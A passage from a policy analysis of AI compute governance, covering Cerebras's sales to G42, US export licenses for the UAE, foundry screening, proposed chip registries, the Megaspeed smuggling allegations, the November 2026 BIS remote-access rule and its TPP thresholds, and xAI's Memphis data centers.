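A developer that runs its own machines still needs a supplier, which may be the last outside company that knows where the machines went. Cerebras, a Californian maker of wafer-scale processors, shows what a supplier can and must find out about its customers. For years it sold most of its output to G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi whose past links to China worried American officials. The US government separately reviewed G42's plans to acquire shares in Cerebras and to have machines shipped to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but it would not have conducted either review for an American buyer.

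### What G42 bought

G42 committed to buy $1.43 billion of systems and services from Cerebras, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. The two companies also built a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy for projects such as the Arabic language model Jais. Cerebras ran the first one, which opened in Santa Clara, California, in 2023. G42 could therefore train models on Cerebras hardware that never left the United States.

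Cerebras has depended heavily on two customers in Abu Dhabi. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Cerebras (2026) reports that one of them, G42, provided 85 percent of its $290.3 million revenue in 2024. In 2025, G42's share fell to 24 percent of $510 million, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) provided another 62 percent, bringing their combined share to 86 percent. Accounting rules treat MBZUAI as a related party of G42.

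Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* puts revenue from US-billed customers at $282.7 million in 2024 and $187.6 million in 2025. But all of Cerebras's customers other than G42 paid it about $44 million in 2024, so at least $239 million of that year's US-billed revenue must have come from G42. By the same arithmetic, at least $116 million of the 2025 figure came from G42 and the university. A regulator who sorted sales by billing address would have mistaken G42 for an American customer. The figures are consistent with the supercomputers in the United States, but a billing address doesn't prove where a machine is.

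Outsiders know all this only because Cerebras wanted to go public and had to describe its main customers to investors. A company with the same customers that stayed private would not have had to disclose them.

### The review of G42's investment

G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by April 2025, which would have given it more than 5 percent of the company, as Edwards (2024) reports in *Report Cerebras likely to delay plans of going public*. Both companies voluntarily notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks.

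The review was sensitive because G42 once had close ties to the Chinese company Huawei. G42 had to cut those ties and sign a national security agreement with the United States before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). Cerebras and G42 tried to avoid the review by switching to non-voting shares, which they argued did not require one, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw their notice. The committee continued its review, and Cerebras missed its planned October listing.

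On 31 March 2025, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee (Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*), but it withdrew its first IPO filing that October. By December, G42 was no longer on the list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025).

G42 soon returned as a shareholder. Cerebras gave it two warrants, in December 2025 and April 2026, and G42 used them to buy about 3.5 million non-voting shares for one cent each. At the May 2026 offering price of $185, those shares were worth about $650 million.

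The review delayed a stock-market listing, but it is a poor model for customer screening because the committee's power came from G42's purchase of shares. If G42 had bought only machines, in any quantity, the committee would have had no investment to review.

### Export licenses, and a way around them

US rules required a license to ship advanced AI hardware to the UAE. Cerebras obtained licenses to export its current systems and the future CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The licenses required Cerebras and its customers to accept "rigorous security and compliance obligations" to prevent diversion and abuse. BIS can revoke a license if Cerebras or a customer breaks the conditions, and Cerebras could also face fines or criminal penalties.

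These licenses come closer to customer screening than anything else in the case. BIS reviews the buyer before the sale, and the seller remains responsible for some of what happens afterwards. Cerebras warns investors that meeting the license conditions will take more staff and technology.

In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for G42 and its cloud company Core42 to receive advanced chips in the UAE. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026), also exempts UAE government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Every end user of the exported hardware must be on the approved list. BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year.

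The list does not name MBZUAI, Cerebras's largest customer of 2025. The approval covers government agencies but not state-owned companies or organizations that depend on government grants, so MBZUAI may still need licenses.

Without a license requirement, Cerebras would no longer have to enforce security conditions under its own license for each new shipment. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, insists that security will not slacken. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he describes a "regulated technology environment" that guards against both physical diversion of chips and unauthorized access to them, and which he says grew out of an agreement between the US and UAE governments. That agreement may well be effective, but outsiders have to take Core42's word for many of the remaining safeguards.

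The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for renewed approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists do not know what becoming a "U.S. company" requires. It might mean incorporating in an American state or selling a majority of the shares. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites people familiar with the talks who said Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42.

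If G42 became a US company, its training runs might no longer trigger reports under the January 2024 cloud proposal, even if its staff and machines stayed the same. Cloud providers would still have to identify any major foreign owner of G42.

### Selling a machine, exporting it or running it

No general rule appears to require an accelerator maker to find out who owns an American buyer, ask what the machines are for, or tell the government about the sale. But US companies may not deal with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions lists, so a careful seller checks the buyer's name. A seller also breaks export law if it supplies a chip knowing that the buyer plans to export it illegally. A sale to a US laboratory for its own building in Texas raises neither problem.

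Cerebras names only one customer identification rule among its regulatory risks, the 2024 proposal. The company was still monitoring that proposal in May 2026, though it would not apply to Cerebras's hardware sales.

US export controls treat machines that a foreign company buys and keeps in the United States much like machines bought by an American. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Its access to chips in Abu Dhabi depends on an approval that expires in 2027, but it appears to need no export license for the New York site because the chips there don't leave the country.

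The position changes when Cerebras keeps the machines. It rents training time by the week or month and reserves whole blocks of capacity for large customers. If those customers run their own software, this is IaaS, and the 2024 proposal would require Cerebras to identify the foreign ones. Cerebras also runs some machines in customers' own data centers. Whether the proposal would apply there is less clear, for the same reason it would be at Abilene if OpenAI owned the servers and Oracle managed them.

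| Arrangement | What US law requires of the maker | What the maker knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a US buyer | Avoid sanctioned buyers and known plans for illegal export | The delivery address and any requests for support |
| Sale to a foreign buyer that keeps the machine in the US | The same | The same, or much more if the maker also runs the machine |
| Export | Obtain a license and meet its conditions, or confirm that the buyer is exempt | Whatever the license or the support contract obliges the buyer to disclose |
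| Maker keeps the machine and rents it out | Obey sanctions and export rules; identify foreign customers only if the 2024 proposal takes effect | Chips, hours and network traffic |

A single contract can move between these rows. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for running finished models, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras tells investors that its future mix of hardware and cloud revenue will depend partly on how OpenAI chooses to take delivery. If OpenAI took machines instead of a service, Cerebras would stop being its cloud provider for that capacity, although the chips and their user would be the same.

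An accelerator maker can stay in contact with a customer after selling the hardware. Cerebras's systems come with a renewable software subscription, and customers can buy support for one to five years. Through these contacts, a maker could notice that a machine had moved or changed owners. It would learn less about the work done on the machine, since buyers often choose on-premises systems to keep their data private.

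Cerebras already has to pay attention to who its customers are, because its contract with OpenAI forbids it to sell certain products and services to some named competitors of OpenAI. Sellers can evidently check their buyers when a large customer insists on it. It is less clear whether they would refuse a large customer at a government's request. A company that gets 86 percent of its revenue from two related buyers would find that very hard.

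### When the developer designs the chip

A developer can also design its own accelerators instead of buying them from a conventional chip seller. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would do this and deploy 10 gigawatts of its accelerators with Broadcom, which remains an outside supplier. If a developer also did Broadcom's work, the main outside suppliers left would be the foundry that manufactures the chips and the packaging firm that joins the finished silicon to other parts and tests it.

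Foundries and packaging firms have had their own screening duties since January 2025. American export limits depend on how powerful a chip is, which a foundry might not know. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in the rule's introduction that a foundry's contract could forbid it to examine the design, and that even the design file might not show how powerful the chip is. The bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a customer could order a chip with slightly fewer transistors and have another firm package it into something more powerful.

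The 2025 rule therefore starts from the assumption that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, which needs a license to go anywhere in the world. A foundry or packaging firm can overcome the assumption in three main ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer after an application.
- The designer is "authorized", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed friendly country, has no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
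- The foundry, or a packaging firm that BIS has approved, vouches for technical features of the finished chip that put it below the limits.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Since 13 April 2026, a chip designer has qualified only if it has a pending application for full approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the designer applies. The UAE moved into one of the friendly country groups in July 2026, so Emirati chip designers may now be able to use this route too.

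BIS tightened the system on 16 November 2026, in a rule that also restricts remote access to chips in foreign data centers. National Law Review (2026) explains that a foundry or packaging firm can no longer simply vouch for a chip if the designer or its parent is in China or other countries on three US restricted lists, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer must now generally be approved or authorized. A second provision requires a license to supply AI-class chips to any destination if they were made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

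Both rules target Chinese companies that order powerful chips through intermediaries or lie about what they are ordering. OpenAI has no reason to lie, since its chip is openly meant for AI and it is free to use such chips in the United States. But American designers aren't exempt from the paperwork. If OpenAI counted as the designer and had only authorized status, the foundry would send BIS information about OpenAI. If Broadcom counted as the designer and already had full approval, those reports would be unnecessary. Either way, BIS would not learn what OpenAI trained on the finished chips.

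A foundry could still give a regulator a useful early estimate of how much computing power a developer was about to gain. It knows how many wafers a designer has ordered and roughly how many working chips each will yield, months before those chips reach a data center. It wouldn't know which building the chips were going to, or whether they would train models or run finished ones.

### Keeping track after the sale

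Two kinds of proposal would give governments information about chips after they leave the maker. A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of each accelerator, and owners would have to report when they sold, moved or scrapped one. A location check would make the chip itself provide evidence of where it is.

BIS's November 2026 rule creates something like a small registry for exports. American companies can receive chips in the five newly restricted countries without a license if BIS gets a monthly report. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, the quantity and the processing performance. BIS will therefore know more about an American company's new accelerators in Malaysia than about its accelerators in Texas.

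The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, make license holders report diversion or tampering, and let the Commerce Department keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. The bill does not appear to have become law by November 2026, and National Law Review's account of that month's rule describes no location checks.

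The usual method of checking a location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract its key and use it to answer from a decoy. A server in Abu Dhabi could show that one of G42's chips was not in China, but it couldn't show that the chip was in the right building or who was using it.

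Location checks would add very little for frontier training in the United States, because the bill covers exports and the sites of American developers are mostly public. A registry that included domestic sales would be more useful. Executive Order 14110 relied on companies to report their own large clusters, and reports from sellers would have given the government an independent way to check those disclosures.

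Such a registry would be fairly easy to set up because few companies supply accelerators for frontier training and the machines have to be delivered to a physical address. To hide a cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer would have to keep the purchase out of every major supplier's reports or get the chips from many earlier buyers.

Resale is the obvious weakness, because a maker knows its first buyer but may not find out when that buyer sells the machines. Leasing can cause confusion even when everyone is honest. A registry of owners would list a financing company for many of Anthropic's TPUs, so it would also have to record the operator and the main user.

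Replacing broken chips would complicate reporting, but it would not be a serious problem for a regulator looking for frontier training runs. If the owner of 100,000 chips replaced 5 percent of them a year, it would have to report 5,000 replacements, and some of the chips reported as broken might turn up elsewhere. Missing 5,000 chips would barely change the regulator's estimate of what the developer could train. It would matter a great deal if the aim were to stop smuggling, where even a few hundred chips are worth hiding.

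Confidentiality is the strongest objection to a domestic registry. Although serial numbers and addresses don't reveal a customer's data, they do show the size and timing of its next cluster, which competitors would want to know. The government would have to protect the records from leaks and hackers. Location checks would require more of owners, because machines on a closed network would have to answer messages from outside, and some owners would regard that as a security hole.

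A duty to report sales would at least be easier for sellers to meet than a duty to judge their customers. Cerebras could hardly have afforded to turn G42 away, but it was able to tell investors how much of its revenue came from G42.

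## Megaspeed and the US remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell advanced American chips to data centers abroad have had to find out who rents the computing there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed this duty in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, so it took effect before the agency had considered public comments. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they may not freely buy. The duties attach to the hardware, not to a cloud contract, so it matters much less whether a leased site counts as infrastructure as a service. But the rule applies only outside the United States, and only to computing for users from China and other listed countries.

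### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

US export controls cover commodities, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. BIS took this view in a 2009 advisory opinion, writing that "[t]he service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

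The point became important once BIS restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions by requiring a license to ship advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of American AI chips, as data centers there sold computing to Chinese customers.

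In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide. Its guidance that month warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew a foreign cloud company would train models for a Chinese-headquartered firm, but only if the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Renting computing power to such firms for ordinary commercial use therefore appeared to be legal. BIS issued further guidance on chips for Chinese-headquartered firms in June 2026. Sellers still needed a license to supply such a firm's own site abroad.

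In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover renting by letting BIS control the use of American chips over a network. WilmerHale notes that BIS supported the bill, which has not become law. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate also passes it.

Meanwhile, the government loosened its restrictions on direct sales. It agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and a rule published in January 2026 set conditions for the licenses. The buyer must use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. Chip owners in China thus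 had to screen their remote users ten months before BIS required something similar of data centers elsewhere.

### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years (Silberling, *The unfolding Jensen Huang scandal*, 2026). Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026) names the Chinese technology company Alibaba among Megaspeed's customers. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 and later handed the case to the Justice Department, according to the New York Times, as cited in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

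Investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China. Expansión reports that an American official visited a Malaysian data center in 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, which raised the concern that someone planned to ship it onward. Shipping the chips to China would have been smuggling, which was illegal long before November 2026, but many in the industry thought it was legal to rent them to Alibaba from Malaysia.

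Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its operations and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. The company repeated that statement in November 2026 and hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Nvidia also says investigators "debunked" the claims of diversion.

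The Malaysian ministry disputes part of this account, saying it never cleared the company and that its visits were routine, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The ministry is now checking whether anyone re-exported the chips, but has announced no finding of wrongdoing. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six individuals, partly over whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere.

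The case drew much more attention after the New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence agencies believed a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry and Megaspeed, which she has since left, deny this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November after reports about their relationship. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody has accused him or Nvidia of illegal chip sales.

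Megaspeed's business also shows how hard it can be to identify who is using a chip. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, is a colocation tenant that rents space in data centers and brings its own servers. The landlord's customer is therefore a Malaysian company, with at least one more contract between that company and the Chinese user.

Corporate records show another connection between Alibaba and Megaspeed. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to an Alibaba-owned Singapore company to secure its obligations under a contract, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Culper Research alleges that Alibaba may have financed billions of dollars of Megaspeed's chip purchases through that company. Culper is a short seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, so its claim needs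 independent support. The pledge alone doesn't show who paid for the chips or used them.

### More than 12 million TPP

The core of the new rule is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller needs a license to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A covered company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. Those countries include Russia, Iran and China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

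Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 can perform just under 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the advanced chips in a group. National Law Review calculates how much hardware would exceed the threshold.

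| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. At the peak speed and 34 percent utilization used earlier for the Abilene buildings, 758 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Their servers would draw roughly 1 megawatt, while in its May 2025 guidance BIS singled out data centers above 10 megawatts for closer scrutiny.

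A cluster just above the threshold could still train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. The cluster's aggregate TPP was about 32 million, nearly three times the new limit. BIS has set a considerably stricter limit than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

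The threshold measures capacity, not the total computing a customer does. A data center that gave a Chinese company 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed it, while one that gave the same company 700 for five years would not. The threshold appears to apply to all covered customers combined, so a provider with ten small Chinese customers would have to add up their capacity.

The rule also combines capacity at "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if they are connected only digitally. Two linked sites that each gave a Chinese company 400 H100s would together provide 12.7 million TPP, so the rule would apply even though neither site exceeds the threshold alone.

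The rule is less clear about a customer that rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated providers. The sites might count as linked if the customer trained a single model across both, but the providers might not know about each other. The license requirement depends on knowledge, and the rule creates no central record in which BIS could add up the two contracts.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The provider must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may use the computing only for the recommender system. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that include generative models. A provider may have to rely heavily on the customer's word for this, because a recommender system and a language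 model can run on the same chips and the provider usually can't see the customer's code.

### Sellers must ask about their customers' customers

BIS expects a seller to obtain information about a data center's own customer checks and to be able to produce it on request. The checks must cover whether Chinese or other listed persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

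The rule promotes customer screening indirectly. A foreign cloud company without adequate records may be unable to buy American chips, which gives it a strong commercial reason to keep those records, even though the rule does not explicitly require every such company to run an identification program like the one in the 2024 proposal. BIS also avoids having to inspect thousands of foreign companies itself, because a few large suppliers make much of the inquiry.

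The ownership check covers more companies than the license requirement. A license is required only if a user's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that BIS seems to want sellers to consider control as well as ownership when they identify the parent. A Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder would therefore need careful review, even if the review found that no license was needed.

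Working through an intermediary does not avoid the rule either. Suppose a Singapore laboratory rents machines in Malaysia and trains a model for a Chinese client. The client never logs in, but Holland & Knight explains that the rule also covers access for a customer that trains models for a covered company or provides models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation. A data center would have to ask its customers about their own clients, which few commercial customers will want to discuss.

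The duties continue after delivery. A seller that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use would need BIS's approval. If a Malaysian data center bought its chips for local businesses and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the owner or operator would have to apply for the license. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. A colocation tenant such as Speedmatrix would therefore be responsible for the servers it brings, whether or not its landlord knew who used them.

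A data center that already provided this much computing to covered companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule's separate license requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of who the data center's customers are.

Nvidia has also set its own limits on sales to companies that rent mostly to Chinese customers. It can do this without waiting for a license decision, and few cloud companies can do without its chips. But the limits cost Nvidia sales. Observer reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. That figure presumably leaves out Singaporean buyers such as Megaspeed. Because the limits are voluntary, Nvidia could also easily relax them when sales are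 weak.

### Was renting already illegal?

In the most contentious part of the rule, BIS now argues that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies the control if a Chinese company was the real buyer of the chips, even through a go-between, or if it remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing. BIS tells companies that have violated the control to report themselves.

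The two controls overlap only partly, because one depends on the amount of computing and the other on the customer's share of the data center.

| Data center | Chinese customer's use | Above the new threshold? | Above 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s, or 9.5 million TPP | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 H100s, or 95 million TPP | Yes | Yes |

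BIS has a reasonable textual argument. Chips can be "for" a company that never receives them, just as an agent can buy a house for a client. If a data center orders chips because one Chinese customer has agreed to use nearly all of them, it is natural to say the chips are for that customer.

BIS's earlier actions count against its interpretation, however. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to address Chinese access to chips through cloud services. It would have had little reason to ask if the rule already covered the main cases. Its guidance of May 2025 dealt with training for weapons and military intelligence, and it later supported a bill to control remote access. National Law Review doubts that many companies in China and Southeast Asia expected this interpretation. The 50 percent test is especially hard to derive from the words "for an entity", which contain no number.

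A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument against a penalty, particularly if it rented capacity to many customers, but a weaker one if a Chinese company had arranged or financed the purchase of its chips. No public finding establishes that Alibaba paid for Megaspeed's chips. If investigators proved that it had, BIS could treat the sale as one for a Chinese company even if the chips had never left Malaysia.

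### Four users

Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 1,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, to train a model.

If it rents them from a Malaysian cloud company, the new control applies in full. The supplier needs a license to sell the chips if it knows about the customer, and the cloud company needs one if it takes on the customer after the chips arrive. BIS would learn the customer's identity from the application. But the rule doesn't require a separate report on training, so BIS might learn little about the model unless it asked for details or made them a condition of the license.

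Owning the site in Malaysia would not help the company, because the 2023 control already required a license to sell it any number of advanced chips for any site in the world. An American developer that moves from renting to owning is no longer screened as a cloud customer, whereas a Chinese developer that does the same can buy the chips only if the sale is licensed. Once the Chinese developer has the machines, however, no cloud company can observe how it uses them. A dishonest buyer would probably do best to purchase through a company that concealed its Chinese owner, so the seller's checks on who owns the buyer matter more than any monitoring of the building.

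The new rule doesn't apply if the Chinese company rents the chips in Texas, whether it rents 1,000 or 100,000. National Law Review explains that chips in an American data center have not been exported, and that the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Sanctions and other export controls may still prohibit particular customers, such as some military users. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify this customer and report a sufficiently large training run, but BIS never finalized it.

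Treating Texas differently has some logic. An American court can order a provider in Texas to hand over its records, and the chips would have to leave the United States before they could be smuggled into China. But a model that a Chinese company trained in Texas would be just as capable as one it trained in Malaysia, so a rule meant mainly to limit Chinese access to computing would cover both places. There would be less need to count what Chinese customers rent if the main aim were to prevent smuggling.

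The fourth user is an American laboratory training in its own building in the United States. It exports nothing, rents to nobody and has no covered user, so the rule imposes no requirements on it or its chip supplier, regardless of the size of the training run.

| User | Does the rule require a license? | Who has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | The chip seller and the cloud company |
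| Chinese company with its own site in Malaysia | Yes, and the 2023 control already did for chips bought since then | The chip seller |
| Chinese company renting in the United States | No | Nobody under this rule |
| American laboratory in its own US building | No | Nobody under this rule |

An American company can receive chips in Malaysia without the new country license, but WilmerHale finds no exception to section 744.24 for data centers that US-headquartered companies run abroad. An American cloud company would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese customer, but not to rent out the same number in Virginia. If an American laboratory rented machines in Singapore and supplied its models to Chinese companies, its provider might also need a license.

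### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Section 744.24 mostly stays within that power. It requires a license to ship a chip because of what the recipient will do with it, and BIS has long restricted exports for particular uses, such as making missiles. A court would probably uphold this part of the rule.

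The legal basis is weaker when a data center already has its chips and takes on a new customer. BIS classifies the change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, although the chip doesn't move and its owner stays the same. The regulations already defined such transfers to include a change of end use before this rule. Critics can reply that the data center is still selling computing time, as it did before, and that BIS said such a service was outside the regulations.

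Existing Chinese customers are the hardest case for BIS. If a data center has rented to the same Chinese company since 2024, the company's use doesn't change in November 2026. The rule still requires the data center to get a license within 90 days, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against data centers that fail to get one. The threat may be enough in practice, since a data center that can't buy American chips will struggle to stay competitive.

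BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that it doubted its own powers. This isn't conclusive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have. The government also seems to have been divided. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's own announcement, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A recent executive order substitutes the term "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".

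A lawsuit would also face obstacles. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export controls from much of the usual judicial review of agency rules, although a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers. Many of those most affected are foreign data center operators that depend on BIS's goodwill for future licenses and may prefer to negotiate. They can also file comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS could revise the rule in response.

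Even if the rule is lawful, it is hard to enforce abroad. Malaysia's trade ministry says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account, according to The Business Times. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permits for exporting or re-exporting advanced American chips. Those permits can help against smuggling but don't cover remote access by a Chinese customer in Shanghai, so BIS must rely mainly on its leverage over chip supplies.

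### What new hardware would do to the threshold

A TPP threshold adjusts to new products more easily than a limit on the number of chips, because BIS doesn't have to decide how many B300s equal one H100. But as chips improve, the same threshold allows fewer of them. Four GB300 racks already exceed it. A single rack slightly more than three times as powerful would also exceed it, and a data center would then need a license to rent even one to a Chinese company. If ordinary businesses come to use that much computing, BIS will receive many applications that have nothing to do with training advanced models.

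TPP is also an imperfect measure of how useful a chip is for training. Multiplying speed by bit length prevents a maker from lowering its chip's score by quoting performance at a different precision, but the score uses whichever precision gives the highest result. The B300 scores 50 percent higher than the B200 mainly because of faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is generally more useful for running finished models than for training them. TPP also ignores the speed of the network between chips. A wafer-scale processor that spends less time on communication could get more training done than a group of GPUs with the same total TPP.

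Analog and photonic processors would be harder to score, since their precision isn't a fixed number of bits. BIS would need to choose an equivalent, and a poor choice could understate a powerful machine's performance. The rule also counts only chips that export controls already list. A data center could use thousands of weaker chips, each below the limits, and none would count toward the 12 million. Training a large model this way is inefficient today, but better networking or algorithms could make it more practical.

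Where the hardware comes from may matter more than how it works. BIS controls many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and National Law Review notes that such a chip remains controlled after a foreign company builds it into a server. If Chinese manufacturers could produce good training chips without that technology, a Chinese developer could install them in its own building in Malaysia. No seller would have to ask BIS for a license or find out who was using the machines.

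## xAI's own data centers in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models in its own data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, so no cloud company screens it or reports its training runs. Outsiders have learned where the data centers are and roughly how big they are, sometimes months late, from power approvals, air permits, lawsuits, satellite images and Musk's posts. These sources don't show which models xAI trains there. In September 2024, BIS proposed asking the owners of large computing clusters for information directly.

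### Colossus, 2024 to 2025

The first site, Colossus, occupies a former Electrolux factory. An official of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, told WREG that xAI was in talks on 3 March 2024 and wanted the site running by 1 June. The Chamber announced the project in early June, so the talks had been private for about three months. According to Michigan Public (2024), Musk later wrote that Colossus came online over the Labor Day weekend and took 122 days "from start to finish". By that count, work began around 3 May, a month before the announcement.

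The power records date from after the machines were already running. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that supplies the region's electricity, approved power for xAI in November 2024, according to LPM (2024). The approval covered 150 megawatts, enough to run all 100,000 of the site's GPUs at once (Tom's Hardware). In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the city utility was still arranging a substation to deliver that power and had a second request for 150 megawatts under review. xAI was using temporary generators at the time and already discussing a much larger expansion. Grid power arrived by 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*.

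The generators were gas turbines, which normally need an air permit. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* describes how xAI relied on an exemption to run up to 35 of them without a permit for as long as a year. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, at least six months after Fortune reported that generators were running. In spring 2025, Memphis's mayor said only 15 turbines were in use, but the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal images in which 33 appeared to be hot. An ordinary photograph would not have shown how many of the turbines on the site were running.

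### Colossus 2, 2025 to 2026

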